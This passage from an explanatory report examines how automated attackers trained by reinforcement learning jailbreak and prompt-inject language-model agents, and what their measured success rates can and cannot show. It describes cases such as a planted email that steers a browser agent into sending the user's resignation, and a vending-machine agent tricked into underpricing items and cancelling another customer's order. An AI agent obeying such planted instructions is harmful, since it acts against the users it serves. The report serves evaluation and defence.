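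The trained attacker used 17 to 34 queries per request on average, and PAIR used 29 to 57. Training clearly helped in only one of the six rows, GPT-3.5 Turbo with the Moderation judge. The other gains were between 0.4 and 5.1 points, with standard errors of roughly 3 to 5 points. On GPT-5.4-mini, PAIR leads the trained attacker by 15 points when Llama Guard is the judge but trails it by 13 when OpenAI's classifier is.

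The same method did better at fooling BERT classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset it cut the classifier's accuracy to 2.0%, with 13 queries per example. Four older attacks cut it to 1.3% but needed 1,000 queries, partly because they had access to only the classifier's answer, not its confidence.

The team did not try more advanced commercial models because providers ban accounts that send such prompts. Other outside testers risk the same bans, so the public evidence on the strongest deployed models comes largely from their developers.

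### Attacks on OpenAI's own products

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against a product already in use. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. The attacker sends a draft of the text it plans to plant to a simulator, which runs the agent as if it had come across the text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the draft and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.

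OpenAI let the attacker see the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, to keep it ahead of them. Because of this access, outsiders may take much longer to find the attacks it finds, and its failure to find any would be stronger evidence of safety than an outsider's failure.

The attacker found injections that steered the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks of this class, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around it.

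OpenAI did not publish the attacker's success rate before or after the update, the number of attacks it tried or found, its query budget, or the agent's performance on ordinary tasks afterwards. The announcement is good evidence that the old agent had serious weaknesses, but readers cannot tell from it how much the update reduced them.

GPT-Red later attacked another live system, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It received a description of the agent and practised on a close simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item costing over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The attacks worked on the production system even though GPT-Red had only partial knowledge of its underlying model and design, but one system isn't enough to tell how often attacks transfer from simulation in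 this way.

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with an untrained GPT-5.5 on ten tasks that involved attacking a coding agent to steal data. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. In AutoInject's results, too, training mattered most where an untrained model rarely succeeded.

### Newer figures from system cards

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported higher failure rates for attacks that reached agents through tools and outside content.

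OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injections per query, up from 96.23%, so the failure rate fell from about one query in 27 to one in 476. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%.

The per-query rate may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, because at 0.21% per query, 100 independent queries would have a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so the test partly measures resistance to the kind of attacker Astra was trained against.

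The jailbreak tests in the same card address both problems. Half of the fixed prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, and the multi-turn test used only such attackers. In that test, the model passes at a budget of n attempts only if it resists all n. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the classifiers that protect the deployed product, so the product should be harder to break.

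### What a low success rate proves

A low success rate shows that a particular attacker, with a particular budget, level of access and judge, did not find more failures. Willison (2026) warns that 6,000 failed injections in one real case do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would also fail.

The Meta-SecAlign results support this, since the measured rate ranged from 0% for most of the templates to 96% for the evolutionary search, though on different tasks. Even a single attacker's success rate can vary widely depending on how many rounds are scored. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacker reads the target's replies and changes its approach from round to round. The success rate was 0–1% when they scored only the first round, but that figure leaves out the adaptation the benchmark was built to measure.

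The test environment can also keep the rate low. Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which stopped AutoInject's tests because AgentDojo is designed for agents that act at once. Asking first may well be a good defence, but its value depends on whether users read the question before they agree.

A low attack success rate is more convincing evidence for a defence if the tester shows that the same attacker succeeds without it. If the attacker also fails against the undefended model, its failure against the defended one is no evidence that the defence works. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting, which is some evidence that Spotlighting helped. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 100% and 99%, so Spotlighting had a negligible benefit, if any.

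### What to report with a success rate

Developers differ in how much they disclose. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic has published success rates for four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave no breakdown by kind of agent and did not show how the rates change with repeated attempts. To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know:

- the exact target, including the model version, its reasoning setting, its tools and any filters around it;
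- what the attacker could change and what it could see, such as output probabilities, the target's reasoning or a description of the defence;
- which model the attacker started from, which targets it trained against and with how many queries, and whether the target has since trained on its attacks;
- the budget for each goal, counting rounds, restarts and practice queries as well as final submissions;
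- the judge, its error rate on the responses it flagged, and whether it also supplied the attacker's reward;
- whether the rate is per prompt, per goal or within k tries, with the number of goals, how the tester chose them, and the spread between repeated runs;
- the rates for the same attacker without the defence, and for an untrained attacker with the same budget;
- how well the defended system still does its ordinary work.

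A defence can lower an attack's success rate simply by making the system less useful. The PIGuard filter reduced the evolutionary search's success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.
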